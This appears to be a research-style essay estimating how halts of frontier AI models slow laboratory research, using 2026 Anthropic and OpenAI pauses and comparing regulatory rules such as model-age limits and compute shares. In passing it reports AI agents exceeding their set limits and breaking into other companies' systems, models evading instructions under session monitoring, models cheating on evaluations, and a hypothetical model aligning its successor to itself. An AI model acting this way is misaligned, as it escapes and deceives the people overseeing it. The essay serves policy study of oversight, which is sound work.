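In a hypothetical example, a laboratory has to stop using its strongest model, both for customers and internally. It switches to the previous model, which is 4.67 points behind and costs the same to run. Rebuilding instructions and tools takes 30% of the first week's work. From the second month, the laboratory can run 50% more copies on chips that used to serve customers, which raises its research speed by 7% on the lower of the estimates above. The next model was due after four months and will be 4.67 points better than the halted one. No other model is due before the tenth month.

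| Time | Speed compared with just before the halt | Speed without a halt | Research behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.55 | 1 | 3 days |
| Third month | 0.85 | 1 | 17 days |
| Ninth month, successor in use | 1.26 | 1.26 | 22 days |
| Ninth month, successor also barred | 0.85 | 1.26 | 66 days |

In the bad first week, the laboratory loses only about a day and a half more than it would have with the predecessor alone. Over three months the extra copies more than make up for this, leaving the laboratory 17 days behind, compared with 19 under the simple formula. In this example, the corrections for adaptation and freed compute nearly cancel out.

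Access to the successor model matters far more. By the successor's original due date, the laboratory has lost about 21 days of research, which delays the model by 9 to 16 days. Assuming a two-week delay, staff get it halfway through the fifth month and from then on work as fast as they would have without the halt. If they can't use the successor either, their research speed is still 0.85 in the ninth month, instead of the 1.26 it would otherwise be, and the laboratory falls about one more day behind every three days.

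## Checking the estimate against the halts of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic withdrew its two newest models because of a US government order, which followed a report of a way to bypass one model's safeguards. Between July and September, OpenAI paused the use or training of its own models several times because its agents had gone beyond the limits set for them. Neither company has published a measurement of how much its research slowed. The halts with known dates lasted 11 to 18 days, so even pessimistic assumptions imply a delay of about a week, which outsiders would struggle to notice.

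### Eighteen days without Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government put both under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect at once and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user. The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Fable 5 returned the next day.

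Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, including Claude Opus 4.8, which scored roughly five points lower than Fable 5 on the Epoch index. Anthropic's own researchers may have had a better substitute in Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had given to selected partners in April and which the order didn't name. If Mythos Preview was closer in capability to Fable 5 than Opus 4.8 was, five points overstates what the staff lost.

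It is unclear how many of Anthropic's staff lost access to the models. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. American employees could have kept using both models without breaking the order. Greenberg Traurig describes Anthropic as cutting off all customers, and Anthropic's post refers to all users, but neither mentions internal use by American staff. The company's reason for cutting everyone off hardly applies to its own employees, whose nationality it can look up. American researchers probably kept access, though this is a guess.

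Shared tools weaken the guess. Greenberg Traurig warns that the controls can also apply when foreign employees reach a model indirectly, such as through company systems that automatically pass on their requests. A laboratory where many people share agents would have had to separate users by nationality. Since the order's length was unknown, some teams may have found it easier to move everyone to another model.

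Anthropic argued that the order had removed no unique capability. In its tests, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all found the software vulnerabilities that the report described Fable 5 finding. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and wanted the controls lifted. Even if the results are right, they cover only one reported technique, and in the same post Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

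The gap between Fable 5 and a substitute was therefore about zero on the behaviour that prompted the order. A researcher who used Fable 5 to design experiments would have noticed the loss much more than one who used it to look for common bugs.

There is little public information about what customers switched to. The obvious candidate is Opus 4.8, which Anthropic said was still available. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to record when they lost access and which substitute they used, if any, so some may hold good data that they have no reason to publish. In any case, customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, hardly enough time to reorganise work around it. AI researchers outside Anthropic probably lost even less, because at launch the model gave deliberately degraded answers to questions about building powerful AI models (*Fable's Return and Fallout*).

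Some of the loss continued after the suspension ended. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and Anthropic sends those to Opus 4.8 instead of the restored model. Anthropic said it would reduce the false alarms over time.

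### OpenAI's pauses in July and August

The closest match to a ban on internal use is a case OpenAI disclosed in July. OpenAI had begun internal use of a new model that could work on its own for long periods, then paused that use while it rebuilt the safeguards. The trade publication IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI later restored limited access. A monitoring system now follows each session as a whole and can pause it if the model seems to be getting around an instruction. OpenAI also changed the model's training because the model had lost track of instructions on long runs.

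If the new model was three months ahead of what staff used before, a gain of 5% per point implies that staff lost about 1.1 days of research in each week without it. But that assumes they had already learned to use it well. If few of them had started using it, the residual speed may have been very close to 1.

Later in July OpenAI made a broader cut, described in its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company paused inference by its most advanced models on its research computers for any run that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, which covers a lot of what research agents do. OpenAI restored a more limited way to run code "fairly quickly" and then decided case by case which work could resume.

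In the same post OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This is the closest public statement to an estimate of how much any of the 2026 halts slowed research, but it gives no number. It also combines delays from losing the use of models with delays from rebuilding the research systems, which took people away from their usual jobs. An outside order against a model might not cause the second kind of delay, at least if the laboratory's security was not the reason for the order.

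OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that on 7 August the company concluded it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra (later released as GPT-6 Astra). OpenAI then required its strictest security for all work involving Astra, and on 18 August many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new, more secure systems. It moved safety and alignment work first, so research on making models more capable probably waited longer.

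On 18 August OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point. Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The two-week pause itself didn't stop staff from using the models they already had, so most of the formula for a lost tool doesn't apply to it.

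Rivals didn't join the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, and that OpenAI and Anthropic might end up on different release schedules.

OpenAI may lose more research to its new monitoring than it lost to the two-week pause, because the monitoring has no end date. OpenAI now monitors reinforcement learning and tool-based evaluations for every model of "Sol capability or higher", and all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, that leaves 1/1.2, or 83%, as much AI work. On the earlier estimate that doubling inference compute multiplies research speed by 1.12 to 1.26, this slows research by 3% to 6%, or 11 to 22 days over a year. The true figure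 is probably lower, because OpenAI doesn't monitor all its inference this way and can buy more chips.

### The stop in late September

On 20 September OpenAI stopped a single training run. It then paused all other training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for "our most capable ...", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause was to last until the company had done more testing and confirmed that it had closed the gap in its network controls. OpenAI also decided never to resume training the model from the original run, so it lost the computing power it had put into that model, except for what it had learned from the work.

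OpenAI published its own account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports, quoting the company, that it resumed reinforcement learning and "internal inference of our frontier models" on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* also reports that the company resumed internal use as well as training. So this pause, unlike the two weeks in August, took away tools that researchers were using.

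No part of the pause lasted longer than 11 days. OpenAI counts from 20 September, when it stopped the one run, and it widened the pause later. The wider pause was in force by 27 September, when IANS reported it, so it lasted between 4 and 11 days for most of OpenAI's work.

The scope of OpenAI's halt is less clear than its dates, because OpenAI didn't list the "most capable models". The phrase would certainly include GPT-6 Astra and may include GPT-5.6 Sol, the level at which the August monitoring rules begin. Staff could presumably keep using weaker models, but OpenAI didn't say which ones they used in the announcement that IANS quotes. The ban on inference applied to use with tools, so staff may still have been free to ask the strongest models questions in a plain chat. That would keep much of the benefit for a researcher who wants advice on an experiment, but little for one whose agents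 write and run code all day.

OpenAI also kept using its strongest models for security work. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), it said that after the pause began, it used teams of agents "powered by our most cyber-capable models" to look for weaknesses in its research systems. The agents found several previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI fixed before it resumed training. Without the agents, the search and the pause would presumably have lasted longer. A halt with no exceptions could therefore last longer than one that allowed the halted model to be used for the work needed to end it.

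### What the formula gives for halts this short

The table applies the delay formula (the length of a halt times the share of research speed lost) to the two halts that removed tools for a known time. For Anthropic, it assumes that all research staff lost Fable 5 and fell back five index points to Opus 4.8. For OpenAI, it assumes that all research staff fell back four points, from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol, for the full 11 days. The gains per index point range from 2% to 9%, the range that the evidence supports. The last row assumes that a laboratory whose AI tools make research 2.1 times as fast loses all AI.

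| Gain per index point | Anthropic: residual speed | Anthropic: research lost in 18 days | OpenAI: residual speed | OpenAI: research lost in 11 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.90 | 1.7 days | 0.92 | 0.8 days |
| 5% | 0.78 | 4.0 days | 0.82 | 2.0 days |
| 9% | 0.64 | 6.5 days | 0.70 | 3.3 days |
| No AI at all | 0.48 | 9.4 days | 0.48 | 5.8 days |

For Anthropic, 4 days probably overestimates the loss from the model itself, because some staff may have kept access. If a third of its researchers were foreign nationals (an invented figure) and only they switched, the loss would be 1.3 days. Even losing the full 4 days of research would delay Anthropic's next model by only two or three days, since larger training runs also improve models.

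For OpenAI, the estimate of 2 days could easily be too low. If "most capable" included GPT-5.6 Sol, staff may have dropped to GPT-5.6 Terra, which is two points lower, and the loss would be 2.9 days. If they had been using an unreleased model three months ahead of Astra and went back to Sol, the loss would be 3.4 days.

Disruption from switching matters more in a short halt than in a long one. In the nine-month example, the first week's disruption set research back about a day and a half. Adding the same delay here raises Anthropic's middle estimate from 4 days to 5.5 and OpenAI's from 2 to 3.5. But experiments already in the queue could have kept Anthropic's machines busy for most of the 18 days. OpenAI had less of this protection in September because it had also stopped many of the runs.

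A pause in training needs a different calculation, because research slows mainly in the weeks when staff would otherwise have had the new model. A run that stops for two weeks finishes up to two weeks late, unless the company gives it more chips afterwards. If the next model is 4.67 points better and each point adds 5% to research speed, researchers without it work at 0.79 of the speed they would have had. A 14-day delay therefore loses them about 3 days of research. The same calculation gives about 2.3 days for the 11-day pause in September, in addition to the 2 days from losing the tools.

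This still leaves out the experiments that OpenAI stopped in both months. Laboratories find out whether new methods work by training and evaluating their strongest models, so some researchers would have had little to do except prepare the next run. How much research was lost depends on how many of OpenAI's experiments needed those models, which the company hasn't published. Smaller runs went on in August, and weaker models were probably available for experiments in September, so a complete stop is very unlikely. The September halt lost at most eleven days of research, and even half of that would be a high estimate.

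Both companies probably hold better data than they have published. If American staff at Anthropic kept Fable 5 while their foreign colleagues lost it, the company could compare how each group's work changed before, during and after the 18 days, as economists did with Italian programmers and their neighbours. At a gain of 5% per point, the group without the model would work about 22% more slowly. Eighteen days is a short time to detect that, and the groups shared code, but the comparison would be more informative than a staff survey. OpenAI restored its July workloads one at a time, which allows a similar comparison between workloads restored early and late. It didn't choose the order at random, though, so the early ones may have differed in other ways.

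### Releases that slipped

Release dates are the easiest evidence for outsiders to check, but they are weak evidence of research speed. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said that OpenAI had told the administration it planned to delay Astra. Astra came out in September, but its original release date was never clear, so outsiders can't calculate how long the delay was.

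A later delay, of GPT-6.1 Astra, was longer. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that in a document of 18 November, OpenAI mentioned its training pauses and its decision to postpone the model, which needed more time to meet the company's safety criteria. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November. Research speed depends more on whether OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6.1 Astra during the delay than on when customers got its successor.

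The release schedule shows no obvious break. OpenAI's strongest public models came out in July, September and November, despite its pauses. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 about twelve weeks later and Fable 5.2 ten weeks after that. This is consistent with the small delays in the table, but also with no delay or a two-week delay. Two weeks of progress is about half an index point, which is too small to show up in the Epoch index.

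Outsiders can also misjudge how long a halt lasts. OpenAI published its account of the September pause three weeks after resuming training. Someone who assumed the pause had lasted until then would have counted 33 days instead of 11 and estimated the lost research at about 6 days instead of 2.

Reports since October point to further interruptions. NDTV reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI now requires large-scale testing of its defences to continue frontier training. Exame, summarising an Axios investigation published on 24 November, reports that Anthropic postponed a stage of pretraining to strengthen its security and temporarily suspended some evaluations that gave models internet access. Any effect of the postponement on Anthropic's research would come mainly after the date when staff would otherwise have received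 the new model.

Axios interviewed more than two dozen people with knowledge of the discussions at the two companies. Employees described unreleased models that surpass every public system in mathematics, science and AI research but are harder to control, and some of these models may never be released. The companies are discussing options that include keeping future frontier models internal and stopping the training of more advanced ones. Neither has announced a decision to do either. If they do keep their best models internal, release dates will no longer be evidence of their research progress.

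## Deciding what the order should cover

The US directive of June 2026 named two models, while OpenAI's pause in September covered all of its most capable ones. Both halts ended within three weeks, so the difference in scope had little effect. It would matter much more in a halt of several months, because the scope determines which models researchers can still use as substitutes and whether they can use the next model.

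The table compares five orders that OpenAI could have faced in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra was its strongest public model. It assumes that each point on the Epoch index adds 5% to research speed, that OpenAI can't count on using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 (2 points behind Astra), and that any capability limit is 10 points below Astra.

| What the order covers | OpenAI's best remaining model | OpenAI's residual research speed | Anthropic's residual research speed |
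|---|---|---|---|
| Astra only | GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 points behind | 0.82 | 1 |
| Astra and everything derived from it | GPT-5.6 Sol, 4 points behind | 0.82, perhaps with no successor | 1 |
| OpenAI's models above the limit | Kimi K3 (open-weight), about 9 points behind | 0.64 | 1 |
| All models above the limit, in anyone's AI research | A model at the limit, 10 points behind | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| All models less than nine months old, in anyone's AI research | A nine-month-old model, about 10.5 points behind | 0.59 | About 0.59 |

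At 2% per point, OpenAI's speed would range from 0.92 under the order against Astra to 0.81 under the age rule. At 9%, it would range from 0.70 to 0.48. The lower figure is the minimum for a laboratory whose AI tools make research 2.1 times as fast.

On the first day, an order against only OpenAI's models would slow the company nearly as much as an industry-wide rule. The two differ mainly in how they affect its rivals and what happens in later months.

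### Orders against one model or one developer

An order against one named model makes sense when the defect is specific to that model. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, gives the example of a company that catches its models trying to align the next model to themselves instead of to people. Slowing down would probably help, but the company mainly needs to stop using the model that misbehaved. If it can go back to an earlier model without the defect, research continues at 0.82 of its former speed in the OpenAI example, and the slowdown ends when a sound successor is ready.

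The June directive was a poor fit for this kind of order. If Anthropic's tests were right, several other models could also do what the government objected to, so the danger came from a level of capability they all shared.

An inspector enforcing a single-model order has to check only that nobody is running the model, by seeing where the copies are and what the company's servers have loaded. The developer bears nearly all of the order's burden. That could discourage developers from reporting defects in their own models, at least if reporting leads to an order and staying quiet does not.

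A developer could most easily get around an order halting a model by training the model a little further and renaming it. Extending the order to everything derived from the model prevents this, but someone has to decide what "derived" means. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a case in which a regulated model largely automates the discovery of a new architecture, the developer uses that architecture to train a second model, and the second model discovers another architecture. They ask whether the later models are covered, and whether the answer changes if people or unregulated models did much of the work. US states could well answer these questions differently.

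The order's scope greatly affects how much research slows. A narrow order covers only further-trained copies of the halted model. A broader one adds models trained on the halted model's outputs. The broadest adds every model whose code or design that model helped to produce. At Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the merged code, this would probably include every future model. In the earlier nine-month example, the laboratory ended 22 days behind if it could use the successor and 66 days behind if it couldn't.

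A sensible order would probably cover models trained on the halted model's outputs, which may inherit its fault, but not models that only use its code, which people can read and test. Even this limited order requires much more inspection than an order against one model, because the inspector needs records of where each new model's training data came from. The inspector may also have to trace data outside the company, since laboratories also train on data from other developers' models.

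An order against all of one developer's models above a set level suits a danger that comes from how the company works, such as weak monitoring or networks that don't contain its agents. Withdrawing a single model wouldn't fix these problems. The inspector has to see every model the company uses for research, including unreleased ones. The burden falls on the company, and its rivals may gain. If the order were against OpenAI, Anthropic would have a lot of influence over how severe it was, because access to Fable 5.1 would raise OpenAI's residual speed from 0.64 to 0.90.

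Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for regulating companies instead of models, though they are writing about safety rules in general, not halts. Their rules would apply to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. They mainly criticize using training compute to decide which models the law covers, as a 2024 Californian bill did with a threshold of 10^26 operations. OpenAI's small model o1-mini, released that September, almost certainly fell below the threshold but did better than many leading models at mathematics and coding. Its performance came from a new training method and from using more compute on each answer, and a limit on training compute largely misses both. Companies could also keep their models just under any threshold.

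Some of this criticism doesn't apply to a limit based on the Epoch index, which measures what a model can do, not how much compute went into it. A company-based rule also identifies only which companies to inspect. Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American companies building such systems, so finding them is easy, but a halt order must still specify which models staff have to stop using.

### The AI Futures Project's rule for the whole industry

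If the danger comes from capability itself, an order against one developer doesn't remove it, because the developer's rivals have models that are nearly as capable. The AI Futures Project proposes rules that would cover every US company at the frontier. It wrote them in about a week, after more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support the development of tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. It offers four options:

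- A temporary pause on making frontier models more capable, including internal ones. For example, companies could have to spend all their compute on serving customers.
- Minimum compute shares, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
- A limit on the models that companies may use for AI research.
- A maximum level of risk for each company, as estimated by independent assessors.

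The paper suggests starting with the simplest option and moving towards the risk limit, which it presents as the best option if done well. It suggests using either the compute shares or the limit on research models, but not both.

Its preferred limit on research models is a model-age rule, under which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It considers the alternative, a ban on doing AI research with models that score above a set level on the Epoch index, more complicated. It adds that one country acting alone could keep that level fixed only if the level were fairly high.

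The AI Futures Project argues that the age rule would delay when AI becomes capable enough to sabotage AI research or align the next model to itself. It says the public would also probably get new models before their developers could use them for research, which would give society more time to react. In November, the two leading companies were discussing the opposite, keeping future models internal.

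The third reason is that the rule would slow progress more if AI were speeding up quickly. People who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly might accept the rule, since they would expect it to have little effect. If models improve by 14 points a year, a nine-month gap is 10.5 points, and research runs at 0.59 of the speed it would have with the newest model. If models improved twice as fast, the gap would be 21 points and the speed would fall to 0.35, unless it hit the floor first. But as the rule slows research, models improve less in nine months and the gap narrows. If research supplies 42% of progress, as estimated earlier, the gap would settle at about 9 points and the speed at roughly 0.64.

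Under the age rule, better models become available automatically, whereas a capability limit stays fixed until regulators raise it. A laboratory held to the same score for a year would be about 24 points behind the models it could otherwise have been using, which implies a speed of 0.30, or the floor if the floor is higher. Regulators would have to keep raising the limit to avoid this.

The two rules also affect laboratories differently. Under a limit of 156 points, a laboratory whose best model scores 156 loses nothing and the leader loses the most, so the gaps between laboratories shrink. An age rule sets every laboratory back by roughly the same number of months, varying a little with the timing of releases. A developer that finishes a model about every ten weeks would always be three or four models behind its newest one, or about 9 to 12 points.

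To enforce either rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is doable with some iteration. An age rule also needs a date when training ended, and a reader commenting on the proposal objected that this would be hard to define. Developers often train released models further. If further training restarts the nine months, companies will leave their older research models unimproved. If it doesn't, a company could keep improving an old model and get around much of the rule.

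The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that it has not evaluated limits on research models in as much depth as its other options. It says that any rule of this kind slows a company whether or not slowing makes it safer, and gives the company no reason to choose a safer but more expensive method. Its modelling suggests that the rule would allow faster progress than minimum compute shares at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones.

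### The age rule in Gan's model

Gan models the same rule in the 18-month scenario described earlier. In his equation for the pace of research, he replaces the newest model with the one from a set number of months earlier. To compare rules fairly, he adjusts each so that no milestone arrives more than 12 months late. Twelve months is the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up if the leader stopped.

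The age rule needs a lag of 21 months to cause that much delay, over twice the nine months the AI Futures Project proposes, because capability rises slowly at the start of Gan's scenario. A model from 21 months before the starting point is weaker by only about 13% of his capability range, so research still runs at 74% of full speed. With a nine-month lag, research starts at 83%. But by the end, the nine-month-old model is so far behind that research runs at only 23% of the speed the newest model would allow.

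The starting value of 0.83 is well above the 0.59 calculated from the Epoch index. Gan's equations extend a slow early path backwards, but real models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so 0.59 is probably more accurate for a rule imposed now.

The table gives the month in which the laboratory reaches each of three points in the capability range. I calculated these months by solving Gan's equations for each rule. His version of the compute shares allows 7.7% of compute for capability research and requires 25% for safety.

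| Point in the capability range | No rule | Minimum compute shares | 21-month age rule | Nine-month age rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way | 11.0 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| Halfway | 15.1 | 26.2 | 22.5 | 19.6 |
| The end | 18.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

This agrees with the AI Futures Project's projection. Compute shares cause most of their delay early, and the upper half of the range then takes less than four months. With a 21-month age rule, the upper half takes seven and a half months, although the laboratory finishes at the same time. The nine-month rule delays the finish by 7.6 months.

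Whether a late slowdown is better depends on what happens during the extra months. The AI Futures Project thinks extra months are most valuable late, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan finds that the late slowdown does much worse. In his scenario, full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The next table shows how each rule changes that chance, first if safety research works as well as he assumes and then if it achieves nothing.

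| Rule | Chance of catastrophe if safety research works | Chance if safety research achieves nothing |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75% | 75% |
| Minimum compute shares | 16% | 80% |
| 12-month pause, research compute moved to safety | 20% | 70% |
| More safety research, using customers' compute | 46% | 75% |
| 12-month pause, all compute to customers | 63% | 71% |
| 21-month age rule | 68% | 92% |

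The age rule does badly because part of the danger in Gan's model builds up with every month that a strong model is in use, and the rule keeps the laboratory near the top of the range, where exposure is worst, for longer. The 75% is a judgement Gan took from the AI Futures Project, and he notes that median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%. The ranking of the rules is therefore more informative than the percentages.

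Even the ranking is somewhat unfair to the age rule. Gan's age rule changes only the model used for research and leaves safety research at 5% of compute, whereas his compute-share rule raises that to 25%. Much of the difference between the two rules could come from the extra safety work. The AI Futures Project suggests that regulators could combine an age rule with a minimum share of compute for safety, but Gan's comparison doesn't include that combination.

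Gan also tried ten assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum compute shares cut the chance of catastrophe by at least 15 percentage points under all ten. The effect of the age rule ranged from a 36-point cut, when safety research became more productive as compute grew, to a 12-point increase, when safety research was only a quarter as productive as in the main scenario. So the case for slowing down late depends on safety research being productive, especially towards the end, which nobody has measured.

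### Barring only the leader, or only some activities

Jeremy Howard proposed a much narrower rule in the June posts that Willison reproduced. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI work, and everyone else would have access to it. Howard says that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He doesn't want to slow AI's self-improvement and would prefer to open it up to as many people as possible. But he argues that a company that has the best model and says AI should slow down ought to start by not using that model itself.

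The frontier would still advance under this rule. The leader would go back to its second-best model, usually about two index points behind, and work at 90% of its former speed. Once it trained something better, its old top model would lose first place and the leader's staff could use that model again. New models have typically taken over the top of the Epoch index about every seven weeks, so for a leader that keeps beating its own best model, the rule would work like an age rule of about seven weeks. Rivals would speed up meanwhile. In the September example, Anthropic would have gained two points by using Astra, making its research about 10% faster.

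Howard's rule would still be useful, because outsiders would have better models for research than the leading laboratory's own staff. It would also be easy to check compliance, since the rule bars only one company at a time. But companies could avoid it by not releasing their best model, because public rankings don't include unreleased ones. Giving everyone access would also be a bad idea if the model was dangerous in outsiders' hands, which was the government's concern in June.

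The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes regulating activities instead of models. The government would work out which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute from that activity to serving customers, developing new uses of AI, or researching safety and society's ability to withstand AI-related harms. IFP argues that overall innovation need not slow down, and that a planned response would be better than hastily imposing something like a broad ban on new data centres after a disaster.

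IFP wants near-term policies to meet five criteria. They should target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and be cheap or useful for other reasons in case the risks turn out to be small. They should not systematically disadvantage more cautious companies and countries, or create a regulator that is easy to misuse. A halt order triggered by a company's own report of a defect would disadvantage cautious companies unless their rivals faced the same scrutiny.

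Nobody can calculate a residual speed for this proposal, because IFP would leave the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. IFP isn't arguing that current automation justifies using the thresholds. Restricting one activity could still slow research a lot in some laboratories. For example, if a rule stopped models from choosing experiments, a laboratory that used Claude Opus 5.5 for this would fall back on its human experts, who were 43% as efficient with experiment compute on Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark. The laboratory would keep all its AI help with coding. An inspector would again have to classify what models were doing, in more detail than under an age rule.

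### Safety research and foreign rivals

A rule covering all AI research would also slow safety research, which often needs the strongest models as tools and as subjects of study. Ideally, the AI Futures Project would make exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but it would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Such exceptions are difficult because the same experiment can often make a model both safer and more capable.

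The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish the safety work, so a company that disguised capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and share the results with its competitors. The drawback is that companies won't want to use their best unpublished methods in experiments that everybody can read, which makes the safety work less relevant to their own models. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a small share of compute, such as 5%, let companies keep some secrets out of the published code, and raise the share if the results were good. An order against one model would block much less safety research, because safety staff could use every other model. Researchers may still need to study the halted model to find out what went wrong, and the order should allow this.

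A reader of the AI Futures Project post raised a related worry that, under an age rule, capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the new models were properly aligned. Companies could still sell new models and get feedback from customers, but they would learn less about how the models behave inside an AI laboratory, where sabotage would do the most damage.

Another common objection is that a limit in one country helps foreign competitors. The AI Futures Project estimates that the US is four to eight months ahead of China, and that China would take about a year to catch up if the US stopped, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. It argues that the US could pause for a while and speed up again if China came close. It adds that American companies couldn't currently stop a determined government from stealing their models,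 so racing ahead might mostly give China better models to steal.

Gan models this copying in his paper on international agreements and still finds a problem with the age rule. The foreign rival in his model starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and races at full speed. Without counting the rival, the age rule lowers the chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With the rival included, the rule raises the worldwide chance from 80% to 87%, because the leader slows down late and the rival draws close when both have very capable models. Compute shares that leave 5% for capability research lower the worldwide chance to 41%. These figures assume that the danger ends when either country reaches the top of the capability range. If the rival's development stays dangerous after that, the age rule only lowers the chance from 99% to 97%.

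The objection is therefore stronger against an age rule than against compute shares. It is weakest against an order that covers only one developer, because other American laboratories would keep working.

### What existing law can reach

A government needs legal power to halt a company's models, though the company itself does not. The powers that apply to a single model mostly cover its sale or its transfer abroad.

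The EU AI Act has the clearest example. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict its availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it, and the Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply. But the Act's introductory text says that the duties on models should not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. That probably exempts a laboratory's use of an unreleased model for its own research. The Commission can also ask for measures against serious risks to the EU as a whole, including risks from developing a model as well as selling it, so there is some argument that it could restrict the internal use of a model already on sale. A recall by itself would still let the company's staff use the model on its own servers.

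US export controls can take effect at once, as they did in June 2026, but they leave a developer's American staff free to keep using the model. If a third of OpenAI's researchers were foreign nationals (an invented share) and only they lost Astra, the company's residual speed would be 0.94, compared with 0.82 if all its researchers lost it. A government that wanted to stop all internal use would need a different power.

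The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could require companies to pace development today with little preparation, though it accepts that some of its proposals may need Congress. A reader of its post replied that no statute covers this. The reader considered two emergency laws. The Supreme Court recently read one, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, narrowly in a case about tariffs, and the government has used the other, the Defense Production Act, to make factories produce more, not less. The reader estimated that a new law and the rules under it would take four to six years. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days and that the executive branch had already pressed AI companies to hold back models without a specific law. Both replies could be right, because pressure can stop one model for a few weeks, but a lasting rule on research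 across the industry would have to survive a court case.

State laws so far mainly require companies to disclose information. According to IFP, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use internally, but require no disclosures specific to automated AI research. IFP says neither law would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident in which its agents broke into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also require companies to report regularly and confidentially to the Department of Commerce on the risks of internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Provisions like these would help an official decide whether to issue a halt order, but they don't give anyone the power to issue one.

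An inspector also needs a right of access. METR got its detailed access to Anthropic by agreement, and a reader of the AI Futures Project post noted that a company can narrow such access once an audit threatens to constrain its training. Another reader pointed to banking, where the law gives examiners access that a bank can't really refuse. Without a similar right, outsiders could still check fairly easily whether a company was obeying an order against a model the public already uses, but a limit on internal research would depend on the company's continued cooperation.

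## Setting a capability limit and checking that it is kept

If several developers have reached the dangerous level of capability, a government may set one limit for every model used in AI research. It then has to choose a measure, set a level on it and decide what inspectors will check. The level depends heavily on the measure, since some measures can't distinguish a halted model from the one before it.

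### Choosing the measure

Training compute is the easiest measure to establish because a company can calculate it before a training run starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how courts and regulators might use it as a proxy for risk even under existing law. But a fixed limit on training compute allows more capable models every year, because better methods get more capability from the same compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, this gain is about 7 index points a year.

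METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. A judge or a minister could easily understand this measure, but METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scores the runs in which the model cheated. A 100-hour limit would have barred the model under one scoring rule and allowed it under the other, so an order using this measure would have to specify how to score cheating.

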